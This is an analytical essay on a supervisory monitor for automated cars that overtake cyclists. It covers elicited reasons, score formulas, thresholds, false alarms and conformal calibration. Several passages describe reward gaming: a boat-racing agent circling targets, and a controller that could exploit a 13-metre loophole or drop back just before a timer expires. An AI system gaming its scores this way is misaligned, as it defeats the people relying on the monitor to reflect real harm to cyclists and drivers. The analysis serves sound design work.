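If justifying reasons are facts, it may not matter much that the panel didn't represent cyclists. An expert can know that close following is dangerous, perhaps better than a cyclist does. But another relevant fact is how unpleasant it is to have a car behind you for five minutes, and cyclists know that best. Several of the experts probably cycle, since seven were based in the Netherlands, but the researchers chose them for their knowledge of automated vehicles. The panel didn't represent lawmakers either, and the expert closest to their field was the one who wanted the car to obey the line. A panel of road-safety officials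 might have leaned the other way.

The inferred reasons may also depend on who read the transcripts. Suryana and colleagues report that one author compiled the list of reasons from the transcripts, and other authors helped sort it independently into the four levels. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.77 for moral reasons and 0.62 for tactical ones, but only 0.22 for strategic and 0.18 for operational ones. The coders then discussed their differences until they agreed. These figures cover only the sorting, so they don't show whether a second reader would have drawn the same reasons from the transcripts, which is where inference matters most. One sign that readings could differ is that Suryana and colleagues describe the same expert both as an advocate of strict rule-following on principle and as one of those who would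 accept breaking the rule to overtake.

The questions about the video also mix the two kinds of reason, because they ask why people would act as predicted. "The driver will take over because he doesn't want to be late" explains why an impatient driver would take over, but doesn't show that he should. The analysis separates predictions from recommendations, but sorts the reasons for both into the same thirteen categories. A designer who copies "efficiency" from the list should check whether the experts gave it to explain a prediction or to justify a recommendation.

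### Surveys, observed behaviour and deliberation

A survey can reach far more people than interviews, including cyclists. The best-known example for automated cars is MIT's Moral Machine, which presented people around the world with life-or-death crash dilemmas and found that preferences varied between cultures. But respondents can choose only between the options they are shown, so the survey's writers have already decided which reasons matter. Respondents may also answer as future passengers. Suryana and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Liu and Liu in which participants favoured cars that protect their occupants no matter what.

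Software can also infer preferences from behaviour. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) mentions inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers the goals that would explain observed actions, and methods that predict people's goals from their feedback on some of a robot's actions. Given recordings of commuters, an algorithm might learn that drivers typically cross a solid line after a minute behind a cyclist. Nobody has to explain their reasons, and the data show what people do when they really are late. But the algorithm learns what motivates drivers, including their impatience, and would learn little about the cyclist, who can hardly do anything except keep riding.

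The same limit appears in Suryana's dissertation. In a driving-simulator study, vehicle data captured some aspects of tracking, but behaviour alone could not show whether tracing was present. One of the propositions accompanying the dissertation is that only observing people's behaviour is not enough to understand them fully.

Public deliberation would bring cyclists, drivers and road authorities together to compare their reasons. A driver who thinks cyclists don't belong on the road would have to defend that view to a cyclist, which neither a survey nor a recording requires. Suryana and colleagues describe a method, published by Gros and co-authors in 2025, that computes decisions from attributes such as harm, fairness and legality, and refines them with public participation. Deliberation is slow, though, and the people who take part may differ from those who don't. A group may also agree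 on a principle that software cannot apply, such as "be considerate to cyclists".

Open interviews are useful for discovering people's reasons, and surveys for finding out how many people share them, so it would make sense to interview cyclists first and write the survey afterwards.

### Why the list will have gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give a reason to expect any such list to be incomplete. They compare giving a machine its goals to writing a contract. A complete contract would specify what each action earns in every possible situation, but economists and legal scholars have long recognised that people can rarely write one. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

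Lists of reasons have gaps for similar causes. Designers may never think of a drunk cyclist weaving across the lane, or may decide that the case is too rare to be worth the work. More work would help with these gaps. Other reasons depend on facts that the car cannot detect, such as whether the cyclist is frightened, and adding those reasons to the list would not help the car detect them.

Gaps in the list do more damage when the base controller is optimised for whatever the list rewards. OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. If the supervisory layer penalises a car only for following a cyclist for more than 60 seconds without a break, the car could learn to drop back briefly after 59. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal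 Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to specify the right reward for each.

The argument is about what people can manage in practice, and it doesn't prove that a complete list is impossible. "Treat everyone considerately" arguably leaves nothing out, but software cannot check it, and a checkable substitute, such as a 60-second limit, leaves things out again.

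An incomplete list can still be a sensible choice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that people sometimes leave contracts incomplete on purpose because they expect to know more later. They may plan to renegotiate, or to have a court with better information fill the gap. Law and culture also supply unwritten terms, so a buyer of peas need not specify that they should be edible. For the car, renegotiation would mean revising the list after complaints or incidents, and a traffic centre that can authorise a crossing would act as the court. Unwritten terms are harder to reproduce. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research into machines that fill gaps from law and culture as people do, but do not offer a finished method.

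Revision and later judgement both depend on someone noticing that a reason is missing. If the cyclist's unease is not on the list, no score drops, so the monitor doesn't alert anyone at the traffic centre. The cyclist is also unlikely to know where to complain. Designers who count on filling gaps later therefore need a way to find missing reasons that doesn't depend on the list, such as regularly asking cyclists what it was like to have the car behind them.

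## Turning reasons into scores a machine can check

A supervisor that works without a person needs each reason expressed as a number that software can compute while the car is moving. The Delft supervisor for the cyclist case uses three reasons, one for each stakeholder. The road policymaker wants cars to obey the traffic rules, the cyclist wants a safe and comfortable ride, and the driver wants to arrive as soon as possible. Suryana and colleagues give each reason a "reason score" from 0 to 1 for how well the car's current behaviour satisfies it, and the car replans when any score falls below 0.7.

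### The problem on paper

Suryana and colleagues first state the car's task as an optimisation problem. At each time step *t*, the car is in a state *x*ₜ (its position, speed, heading and rate of turn) and carries out a command *u*ₜ (an acceleration and a steering angle). The car should choose the commands that minimise

Σ *J*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ)

subject to

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ),  *x*ₜ ∈ *S*,  *u*ₜ ∈ *U*,  and *R*ᵢ(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ) ≥ *τ*ᵢ for every stakeholder *i*.

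*J* is the cost function for one step of driving, and the sum runs over all the steps the car plans ahead. The function *f* predicts the next state, *S* is the set of safe states, and *U* is the set of commands the car can carry out. These parts are standard, and only the last condition is new. In it, *R*ᵢ is a stakeholder's reason score and *τ*ᵢ is that stakeholder's threshold, which is 0.7 for all three.

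Read literally, this condition makes the stakeholders' reasons as binding as collision avoidance. The car may not choose any plan in which a score drops below its threshold, however well the plan does on other measures. The software that Suryana and colleagues built is more lenient, because it allows a score to drop below the threshold and then reopens the plan for revision.

### The planner and controller underneath

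The base controller comes from earlier work at Delft on simulating traffic. Rahmani, Calvert and van Arem (2025) describe its two levels in *Decentralized Modeling of Vehicular Maneuvers and Interactions at Urban Junctions*.

The upper level is a planner that builds a path from short segments, each of which the car can drive with the steering at a fixed angle. It uses a search algorithm called A\* to find a low-cost chain of segments to the destination. At each step, A\* extends the chain with the lowest sum of the cost so far and an estimate of the cost still to come. In one test, a good estimate let the planner find a path in 0.02 seconds after visiting 22 positions. With only the straight-line distance as its estimate, it visited 12,430 positions and took 6.2 seconds, in which a car at 30 km/h covers about 50 metres.

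Rahmani and colleagues' version of the planner discards any segment that touches a static obstacle or an area that traffic rules forbid. Suryana and colleagues replaced the ban on forbidden areas with a penalty. Their planner adds up four weighted penalties, for the path's length, lack of smoothness, closeness to obstacles and use of forbidden areas. The weight on forbidden areas is normally large enough to keep the car out of the opposite lane.

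The lower level is a motion controller that follows the path. In the tests by Rahmani and colleagues, it predicts the car's movement over the next 1.3 seconds and sets the acceleration and steering every tenth of a second to keep the car close to the path without harsh or abrupt commands. A separate module predicts collisions with moving road users, assuming that each keeps its present speed and steering angle. If it predicts a collision, it brakes the car at a constant rate to stop it before the point of conflict. A car travelling at 5 m/s, 4 seconds from a predicted collision, would brake at 1.25 m/s² and stop after 10 metres. By then a cyclist ahead has moved on, so the car speeds up until the module predicts the next collision.

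### A score for each stakeholder

Every score is 1 while the car keeps within some limit, and beyond that it decays exponentially at a rate of 0.2 per metre or per second.

The policymaker's score depends on the car's distance *d* from the centre line in metres, which is positive in the car's own lane and negative in the opposite one:

policymaker = 1 if *d* > 0, otherwise e^(0.2*d*)

A car one metre over the line scores 0.82, and the score drops below 0.7 only when the car is 1.78 metres over. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper about scoring alternative paths, uses lanes 3.5 metres wide. On such a road, a car in the middle of the wrong lane is 1.75 metres over the line and scores 0.705, so it could stay there for the rest of the trip without triggering the monitor.

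Suryana and colleagues use a gradual score because the experts they interviewed preferred the car to overtake gently and return promptly. But the formula measures only how far the car has crossed, not how long it stays there. Suryana's dissertation adds that some people, such as the police, may see compliance as all or nothing. On that view, any crossing should score 0.

The cyclist's score is the product of a safety score and a comfort score. Let *g* be the distance between car and cyclist in metres, and *t* the total number of seconds the car has spent within 8 metres of the cyclist. Then

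safety = 1 if *g* > 8, otherwise e^(−0.2(8 − *g*))

comfort = 1 if *g* > 8 or *t* < 5, otherwise e^(−0.2(*t* − 5))

The safety formula above is the corrected one. The supervisor paper prints *g* − 8 where it should have 8 − *g*, which makes the score rise above 1 as the car gets closer:

| Distance to the cyclist | Safety score as printed | Safety score with the corrected sign |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 1.00 | 1.00 |
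| 6 m | 1.49 | 0.67 |
| 4 m | 2.23 | 0.45 |
| 2 m | 3.32 | 0.30 |

The companion paper prints the corrected sign. Suryana's dissertation has the wrong sign in the chapter on the supervisor and the right one in the next chapter. The simulation probably used the right one, since the scores fell when the car came close to the cyclist during overtaking. But an engineer who copied the formula with the wrong sign would build a monitor that tolerates tailgating. At a distance of 2 metres, the cyclist's score would stay above 0.7 for almost 13 seconds, whereas with the corrected sign it would be below 0.7 from the start.

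The driver's score depends on *s*, the total number of seconds the car has spent within 12 metres of the cyclist:

driver = 1 if *g* > 12 or *s* < 10, otherwise e^(−0.2(*s* − 10))

This score falls below 0.7 after 11.8 seconds of close following and is down to 0.14 after 20.

Suryana and colleagues support the exponential shape with Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people overweight low probabilities and underweight high ones. They take this to imply that perceived risk shifts rapidly past some threshold. The connection is loose because the finding is about how people weigh probabilities, not seconds behind a bicycle. They also describe the formulas as representative and adjustable, which seems the better defence.

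Using 0.2 everywhere, for both metres and seconds, means that once the car has been close for five seconds, moving one metre closer lowers the cyclist's score exactly as much as following for one more second. This exchange rate isn't based on anything cyclists reported.

### What happens below 0.7

At each time step, the supervisor compares the lowest of the three scores with 0.7. If the score is lower, the planner updates its picture of the scene and searches for a new path, and it can do so with a temporarily reduced weight on forbidden areas. The opposite lane is then merely expensive, so a path through it can win. (The reduced weight can't be the whole explanation. Straight ahead is still the shortest way, so the updated scene presumably includes the cyclist as something to steer around.)

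The supervisor therefore decides when to reconsider but not what to do instead. Suryana and colleagues say that choosing systematically among alternatives is beyond the scope of their work on the supervisor, but the companion paper begins to address it.

As described, the response also doesn't depend on whose score fell. Suppose the cyclist's score drops because the car is too close. Falling back would solve the problem at once, but the reduced weight favours overtaking. If the policymaker's score drops because the car is too far into the wrong lane, the same response lowers the penalty for staying there. It would be safer to reduce the weight only when breaking the rule could improve the score that fell. The weight covers every kind of forbidden area, so reducing it to open the opposite lane could also open a bus lane or a closed road.

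The base controller still handles collision avoidance. None of the scores depends on oncoming traffic, so the driver's score would drop below 0.7 at the same moment whether or not a lorry were approaching. Suppose the cyclist rides at 5 km/h and the car accelerates from that speed to 30 km/h at 2 m/s², the maximum in Rahmani and colleagues' tests. The car takes about 4.6 seconds to get from 12 metres behind the cyclist to 8 metres ahead. It travels 26 metres in that time and an oncoming vehicle at 30 km/h travels 38, so the car needs roughly 65 metres of clear road.

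The planner's own check covers only static obstacles, so the collision module has to handle the lorry. That module can only brake to a stop, possibly in the lorry's lane. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds don't capture how human drivers judge whether it is safe to pass with oncoming traffic or how far they can see in hilly terrain.

### One road, two runs

To test the supervisor, Suryana and colleagues simulated the cyclist case with the base controller alone and then with the supervisor added.

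| | Base controller alone | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Follows the cyclist, stopping and starting | Does the same for 11 seconds, then overtakes |
| Arrival | After 35 s | After 18 s |
| Driver's score | Falls from the 10th second, almost to 0 | Falls below 0.7 at 11.5 s, later returns to 1 |
| Cyclist's score | Fluctuates, then declines | Dips during overtaking, then returns to 1 |
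| Policymaker's score | Stays at 1 | Dips while the car is in the opposite lane, then returns to 1 |

The base controller has no quantity that represents the driver's wait or the cyclist's discomfort. The supervisor's main contribution is to add such quantities.

The scores also make the change of plan easier to explain. An engineer reading the log can see that the car replanned at 11.5 seconds because the driver's score had fallen below 0.7. The engineer can't tell from the scores why the car then overtook instead of dropping back, because that depended on the planner's weights.

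The reported time is slightly earlier than the formulas allow. Even if the car was within 12 metres of the cyclist from the start, the driver's score should have taken 11.8 seconds to fall below 0.7. The small difference could come from rounding or a slightly different setting in the code. It is also a little surprising that the cyclist's score didn't trigger the monitor first, since 6.8 seconds within 8 metres or a single moment within 6.2 metres would have been enough. The car may have spent most of its time between 8 and 12 metres behind the cyclist.

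The experiment ran each configuration only once, so it shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it would. The higher scores at the end of the second run are weak evidence that anyone would be more satisfied, because the formulas that triggered the new plan were also used to calculate the scores. The 17 seconds saved are a more independent measure, but only of what the driver wants.

Suryana and colleagues say the supervisor requires no changes to the core planner, and the scores could run alongside almost any planner. But to make the car overtake, they had to change how the planner treats forbidden areas. If those areas had stayed completely off limits, the monitor would have been triggered and the planner would have returned another path in the same lane.

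### Staying 13 metres behind

The published formulas have a loophole that Suryana and colleagues do not discuss. The explanation below is an inference from the formulas.

A car that stays in its own lane, 13 metres behind the cyclist, scores 1 for all three stakeholders. The policymaker's score is 1 because the car hasn't crossed the line. The cyclist's and driver's scores are 1 because the distance is greater than their thresholds of 8 and 12 metres. The monitor never fires, and the car keeps following the cyclist without overtaking.

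In the companion paper, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit. At the cyclist's speed, a kilometre takes 12 minutes instead of 2. The driver's score stays at 1 for all 12 minutes because it measures time spent close behind a cyclist, not delay.

Few cars would leave a 13-metre gap at 5 km/h, where it amounts to more than nine seconds. But behind a cyclist riding at 20 km/h, the same gap is 2.3 seconds, which is normal for a careful driver. A cautious base controller could therefore end up in the loophole without anyone trying to exploit it. A controller that had learned to keep its scores high could find it too. If the car has followed at 11 metres for 30 seconds, the driver's score is about 0.02. Dropping back two metres immediately raises it to 1, even though this leaves the driver slightly worse off.

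The timers cause a related problem. In the companion paper, Suryana and colleagues specify that a timer runs while the car is close to a cyclist and otherwise keeps its value, and they include no reset. If this rule is applied literally, a car that has spent 12 seconds close behind one cyclist would start below the driver's threshold when it came up behind another an hour later. Carrying the time over might be defensible for the driver, who could lose patience over a trip, but it makes no sense for the comfort of the second cyclist, who has only just encountered the car. Giving each cyclist a separate timer would solve this.

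### If the thresholds were real constraints

The loophole is more serious if the optimisation problem is read literally. The car would then have to keep all three scores at 0.7 or higher at every moment, including while it overtakes, which is impossible in lanes 3.5 metres wide.

The policymaker's threshold allows the car to be at most 1.78 metres over the centre line. The cyclist can be at most 3.5 metres away from the line on the other side, so the two are at most 5.3 metres apart as the car passes. The cyclist's threshold requires at least 6.2 metres. Even in the best case, the cyclist's score drops to 0.58. (This uses the corrected sign and measures distances between the centres of car and cyclist. Measuring between their nearest edges would make the gap smaller still.)

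No overtaking manoeuvre on that road satisfies the constraints. The car may follow closely for up to 11.8 seconds, or for less time if it comes within 8 metres, and after that it must stay more than 12 metres behind. Software that solved the stated problem correctly would therefore use the loophole.

The simulated car could overtake because the software treats the thresholds only as triggers for a new search, so a score may dip below 0.7 during the manoeuvre. The planner is guaranteed to search again, but the new path may be no better than the old one. Treating the thresholds as constraints would guarantee acceptable scores for as long as the car's predictions were right.

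Read strictly, the trigger rule should make the monitor fire again halfway through the overtaking manoeuvre, when the cyclist's score drops. Suryana and colleagues don't say whether it did. A second search would be harmless if the planner returned the same path, but a car that changed path next to the cyclist could be dangerous. Designers could switch the trigger off until the manoeuvre is complete, or judge the manoeuvre as a whole, as in the companion paper, which averages each score over the entire path so that a brief dip has little effect.

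There is also a technical obstacle to enforcing the constraints. The problem statement defines each score as a function of the car's state and command, but the driver's and cyclist's scores also depend on the timers and the cyclist's position, which are not part of that state. An optimiser would have to include these variables and predict the cyclist's position several seconds ahead.

### What the measurements stand for

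Every score replaces a reason with something that the car can measure. The replacement works as long as the two change together, and it is easy to think of cases in which they don't:

| Reason | What the car measures | High score, but the reason suffers | Low score, but the reason doesn't suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker: safe roads through obeying the rules | Distance over the centre line | The car speeds in its own lane | A traffic centre has allowed the car to cross |
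| Cyclist: a safe and comfortable ride | Distance, and time spent within 8 m | The car honks from 9 m behind | Car and cyclist wait side by side at a red light |
| Driver: arriving soon | Time spent within 12 m of a cyclist | The car follows at 13 m for a kilometre | The car follows closely for the last 15 seconds of the trip |

Some evidence supports the choice of measurements. In the companion paper, Suryana and colleagues cite a field test in which cyclists rode faster and kept less space to the side when a car followed them for a long time. They also cite research linking waiting and time pressure to drivers' impatience. These findings support the idea that long, close following is bad for both the cyclist and the driver, but not the assumption that following at 13 metres is fine. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the formulas match people's reasons, and they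 recommend studying whether people feel that a car is responding to their reasons.

The most obvious way to fix the driver's score is to measure delay directly, but this would also count time spent waiting at red lights. A car that could drive at 30 km/h but is travelling at 5 km/h loses five-sixths of a second every second. If the driver's formula used lost time instead of close-following time, the score would fall below 0.7 after about 14 seconds at any distance from the cyclist, which closes the loophole. A car at a red light loses time even faster, so after 12 seconds the monitor would fire and the planner would look for a way into the opposite lane. The score would have to count only delays that could justify breaking a rule, and sensors can't make the moral judgement of which delays those are.

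The driver's score models impatience, which is a motivating reason, so even with a perfect measure of delay it would be the same whether or not the driver had a meeting to get to. The supervisor overtakes after 11.5 seconds either way, so on this point it meets the tracking condition no better than the base controller does. Designers could improve it by having the car ask at the start of the trip whether the driver is in a hurry and adjust the ten-second limit accordingly. The car has no comparable way to find out whether five seconds is too long for the cyclist.

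## Setting the thresholds that trigger an intervention

Every monitor needs a threshold at which it fires. The Delft supervisor fires when a stakeholder's score falls below 0.7, but this score is not a percentage of satisfaction. When the supervisor fires depends as much on where the score starts to fall and how steeply it falls as on the threshold.

### Slope and threshold together

Past its limit, each Delft score decays as e^(−*kx*), where *x* is the excess over the limit in metres or seconds and *k* is the slope. The monitor fires once *x* exceeds −ln(*τ*)/*k*, where *τ* is the threshold. With a slope of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.7, the car has to be 1.78 metres or 1.78 seconds past the limit. The table gives the excess for other settings. (These figures, like the other calculations with the Delft formulas below, follow from the published formulas and do not appear in the papers.)

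| Slope | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.93 | 3.57 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | 3.47 | 1.78 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 1.73 | 0.89 | 0.26 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.49 while doubling the slope to 0.4 leaves the monitor firing at exactly the same moments. A regulator who required "a threshold of at least 0.7" would therefore barely constrain manufacturers, since they could choose any slope. Suryana and colleagues warn that a low threshold delays the intervention and a high one makes the car replan too often, which uses computing time. Setting the slope involves the same trade-off.

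Using 0.7 for everyone also affects the driver and the policymaker unequally. The driver has to wait 18% longer than the ten-second limit before triggering replanning. The policymaker can hardly ever trigger it, since even a car centred in a 3.5-metre oncoming lane scores just above the threshold. On the 3-metre lanes that *CARE Drive* assumes, the same car would score 0.74. For the monitor to trigger replanning when the car is half a metre over the line, the policymaker's threshold would have to be about 0.90.

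The rule for combining the three scores also affects when the monitor fires. The supervisor tests the lowest score. If it tested the average instead, and only the driver's score were falling, that score would have to drop to 0.1 before the average reached 0.7. The monitor would then fire after 21.5 seconds of close following instead of 11.8.

### A second threshold for switching off

The drop in the cyclist's score during overtaking should set off the monitor again. When the car passes at a distance of 1.5 metres, the score falls to 0.27 or lower. If the car is 10 km/h faster than the cyclist, the score stays below 0.7 for about 4.3 seconds. A monitor that checks ten times a second would call for a new plan more than 40 times while the car passes one bicycle.

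The usual remedy, called hysteresis, is to use separate thresholds for switching on and off, as the pendulum's monitor did. Here the monitor could fire when a score falls below 0.7 and be unable to fire again until the score rises above 0.9. The cyclist's safety score reaches 0.9 when the car is about 7.5 metres away, so the monitor would be able to fire again only after the car had passed.

In the simulated run, the driver's score triggered the overtaking. If each of the three scores had its own pair of thresholds, the cyclist's score would trigger a second intervention halfway through the manoeuvre. The pause after an intervention therefore has to cover all three scores. It also needs a time limit, because if the car gives up overtaking and settles six metres behind the cyclist, the cyclist's score never recovers and the monitor never triggers another intervention. The collision check must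 stay active throughout the pause.

Two thresholds don't help when a score jumps past both of them, as the driver's score can whenever the gap crosses 12 metres. A car that keeps stopping and starting behind a cyclist, as the one in the simulation did, could switch the alarm on and off many times. The designers would have to apply the margin to the distance instead, for example by treating close following as ending only when the gap exceeds 16 metres.

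### Five seconds or ten?

The time limits differ between two studies of the same scenario by the same group. In the supervisor study, the cyclist tolerates close following for 5 seconds and the driver for 10. In *CARE Drive*, the limits are 10 seconds for the cyclist and 15 for the driver. If the supervisor's formulas used these longer limits, the driver's score would trigger the monitor after 16.8 seconds, almost halfway through the 35 seconds the trip takes without overtaking.

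Both studies base the cyclist's limit on the same experiment. In *Safety Assessment of the Interaction Between an Automated Vehicle and a Cyclist*, Oskina, Farah and colleagues (2023) had 25 people cycle along a closed 200-metre stretch of road in Delft while a car followed or overtook them. A person always drove the car, but on some rides the researchers told the cyclists that it was driving itself. The car followed 3 metres behind, and on the overtaking rides it did so for 20 seconds before passing. After each ride, the cyclists rated the risk they had felt on a scale from 0 to 100.

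The cyclists' response to long following, which included looking over their shoulders and losing balance, is good evidence for limiting it. It doesn't show whether the limit should be 5 seconds or 10, because the cyclists gave one rating per ride, and Oskina and colleagues say they can't tell which moment each rating reflects. The experiment also provides little evidence about the supervisor's 8-metre zone. At 3 metres, the supervisor's safety score is already 0.37, so its monitor would have fired at the start of every ride, whatever the time limit.

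The cyclists also felt more at risk when a supposedly automated car overtook them than when it followed them, and more at risk when a car passed at 1.5 metres than at 3.5. Oskina and colleagues conclude that following is safer over short distances, and that over longer ones it is better for a human driver to overtake. If a supervisor responds to a cyclist's discomfort by overtaking, an early alarm followed by a close pass could leave the cyclist worse off than no alarm.

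The evidence for the driver's limit is no more precise. For its values, the supervisor study also cites *Reported pushy driving against cyclists in Germany* (2024), an online questionnaire that showed 695 drivers a sketch of a cyclist they could not easily overtake. The drivers reported how often they try to push such cyclists out of the way, and how legitimate and effective they think this is. Their answers can't be converted into a number of seconds, but they suggest that one limit won't fit all drivers, since pushy driving was associated with people's attitudes and goals, and most strongly with thinking it legitimate. A limit fitted to the pushiest drivers would also give weight to the kind of annoyance that doesn't justify anything. *CARE Drive* cites research on frustration behind slow road users for its 15-second limit.

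*CARE Drive* didn't need precise limits for its calibration, because it used a following time of 24 seconds, chosen to be well beyond both limits. But in a monitor, an error of a few seconds in the limit changes when the car crosses a double line. An experiment could produce a better figure by varying the distance and duration of following and giving cyclists a button to press when the car becomes unpleasant.

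### Missed alarms and false alarms

Even with good data, a monitor will sometimes fail to fire when something is wrong (a missed alarm) and sometimes fire when nothing is wrong (a false alarm). Moving the threshold usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates and on how rare the problem is. Suppose a monitor checks driving in ten-second intervals, and the car treats someone badly in 1 interval out of 1,000. The monitor detects 95% of the bad intervals and fires in 2% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 intervals, 100 are bad, and the monitor detects 95 of them. It also fires in 1,998 of the 99,900 good intervals. Only 95 of its 2,093 alarms are correct, which is fewer than 1 in 20.

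The next table compares this monitor's setting with a more sensitive one and a less sensitive one. The rates are invented, but the pattern is typical of rare events.

| Setting | Bad intervals missed, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 99,900 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 99%, false alarms 10% | 1 | 9,990 | 1% |
| Detects 95%, false alarms 2% | 5 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Detects 80%, false alarms 0.2% | 20 | 200 | 29% |

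At the middle setting, the car has about seven false alarms per hour of driving and one bad interval in just under three hours. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the fallback does. There are 21 false alarms for each real one, so acting on every alarm makes sense only if ignoring a real problem is at least 21 times as bad as reacting to a false alarm. That condition seems plausible if the fallback computes a new path and keeps the old one unless the new one is clearly better. It is much less plausible if the fallback relaxes the ban on using the opposite lane. If the fallback is to ask a person, frequent false alarms are also a problem because people start to ignore the alarms.

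Designers can reduce false alarms by having the monitor wait for a second bad reading before it triggers an intervention. If errors in successive intervals were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 2% to 0.04%, giving about 40 false alarms instead of 1,998. The real improvement is smaller because errors tend to persist. A camera that mistakes a signpost for a cyclist will probably do so again in the next frame. Waiting for the second reading also delays the intervention by ten seconds, which may be tolerable when a cyclist is uncomfortable but not when a collision is imminent.

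Two simulated runs are not enough to calculate these rates for the Delft supervisor. The calculation would require many encounters in which someone other than the supervisor has judged whether the car was behaving badly.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases

Conformal prediction, a statistical method for bounding the error of any predictive model's output, can use such judgements to set a threshold with a known error rate. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used it to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. They called their system KnowNo, for "know when you don't know".

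In one of their examples, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth option, E, for anything not listed. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence. (The letters avoid a bias in the obvious alternative, the probability of the whole sentence, which depends heavily on the sentence's length.)

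How confident should the model have to be before the robot acts without asking? With 99 examples and an error rate of 5%, the calibration works like this:

1. Collect 99 situations at random from those the robot will face, and have a person mark the right option in each.
2. For each situation, subtract the model's confidence in the right option from 1. This is the error score, and it is high when the model thought the right answer unlikely.
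3. Sort the 99 error scores and take the 95th smallest. Call it *q*.
4. In a new situation, keep every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − *q*. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

Suppose *q* is 0.8, so the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.7 and the metal bowl 0.25, both remain and the robot asks for help. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.9, no other option can reach 0.2, and the robot goes ahead.

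The figure is 95% because, if the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the right option is among those the robot keeps. In general, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, where *n* is the number of examples and *ε* is the error rate. With fewer than 19 examples, a 5% error rate would require a position beyond the end of the list, so the robot would have to keep every option and always ask.

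This method does not require the model's confidence to be accurate. A poor model has higher error scores, which raise *q*, so more options remain and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced their main model with GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E regardless of their content. The plans were still right 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but the system asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

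### What KnowNo achieved

The results with real robots show what the guarantee costs and where it stops:

| | Kitchen tasks | Sorting toy food in several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 85% | 75% |
| Right plan, with KnowNo | 87% | 76% |
| Task completed, with KnowNo | 76% | 74% |
| Right plan, never asking | 62% | 41% |
| How often the robot asked | 67% of tasks | 58% of steps, 92% of tasks |

The plans met the target in both experiments, but the robot completed only 76% of its tasks in the kitchen, because a correct plan can still fail if the robot drops an object. Ren and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes the robot can carry out the chosen action and that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly. It also assumes that the person answers correctly, which is a large assumption.

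When sorting food, the robot needed help at some point in 92% of the tasks. A person who has to be available for nine tasks out of ten gains little freedom, even if the robot does many of the steps alone. With KnowNo, the robot still asked for help less often than with the simpler method that Ren and colleagues used for comparison, which adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a set level. When that level was adjusted to give equally good plans, the robot using the simpler method asked for help at 72% of steps and at least once in every task.

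The calibration also had to change for tasks with several steps. If each of ten decisions were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten would be right only about 60% of the time. In practice the decisions aren't independent, because what the robot does first affects what it sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treated a whole task as one example and gave it the error score of its worst step. The same problem is larger for a car's monitor, which may make thousands of checks on one trip. Its designers would have to calibrate it on whole encounters or trips to guarantee anything about them.

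*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the idea to teams of robots. Each robot keeps its own set of options and asks another robot or a person for help when more than one remains. Users can see which robot needs help and when, and the success rate they choose applies to the team's whole mission.

### Calibrating the cyclist's alarm

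The same counting could replace the supervisor's threshold of 0.7. Researchers could run the button experiment with 99 cyclists, record each one's score at the moment the button is pressed, and take the 95th smallest score as the threshold. A monitor that fires whenever the score is at or below this threshold has at least a 95% chance of catching the next such moment.

The slope then no longer matters, as long as it is the same for distance and time. Doubling it would lower the recorded scores and the threshold together, so the monitor would fire at the same moments. The threshold would also have a meaning that people could check, unlike 0.7.

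But calibration can't fix a bad score, such as one that stays at 1 while a car follows 13 metres behind the cyclist. If five or more of the 99 cyclists pressed the button at that distance, the 95th smallest score would be 1, and the monitor would fire all the time. To limit false alarms as well, the researchers would need a second sample of 99 moments when cyclists were content. For a false-alarm rate of at most 2%, the monitor may fire only at scores below the second smallest in that sample. If the monitor must fire at scores up to 0.9 to catch enough discomfort, but can't fire above 0.4 without too many false alarms, no threshold meets both targets. The designers would have to find a better measure of discomfort or accept more mistakes.

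### What the error rate promises

The 95% is an average over situations like those in the calibration sample and over the different samples that could have been drawn. With 99 examples, about one sample in a hundred would produce a threshold whose true error rate is above 11%. Ren and colleagues guard against this by using 400 examples and calibrating for a lower error rate than the one they guarantee, so that the guarantee holds for 99 calibration samples out of 100. To guarantee an error rate of at most 15%, for example, they calibrate for about 11%. People needed about an hour and a half to label the 400 examples for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

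An average can also hide poor performance for one group. If nine encounters in ten are in daylight and the monitor catches 99% of the problems there, it can miss 41% of those at night and still reach 95% overall. Designers who care about cyclists at night have to calibrate separately on night-time encounters, and each such group needs enough examples of its own. The average also doesn't guarantee any catch rate for a particular cyclist on a particular evening.

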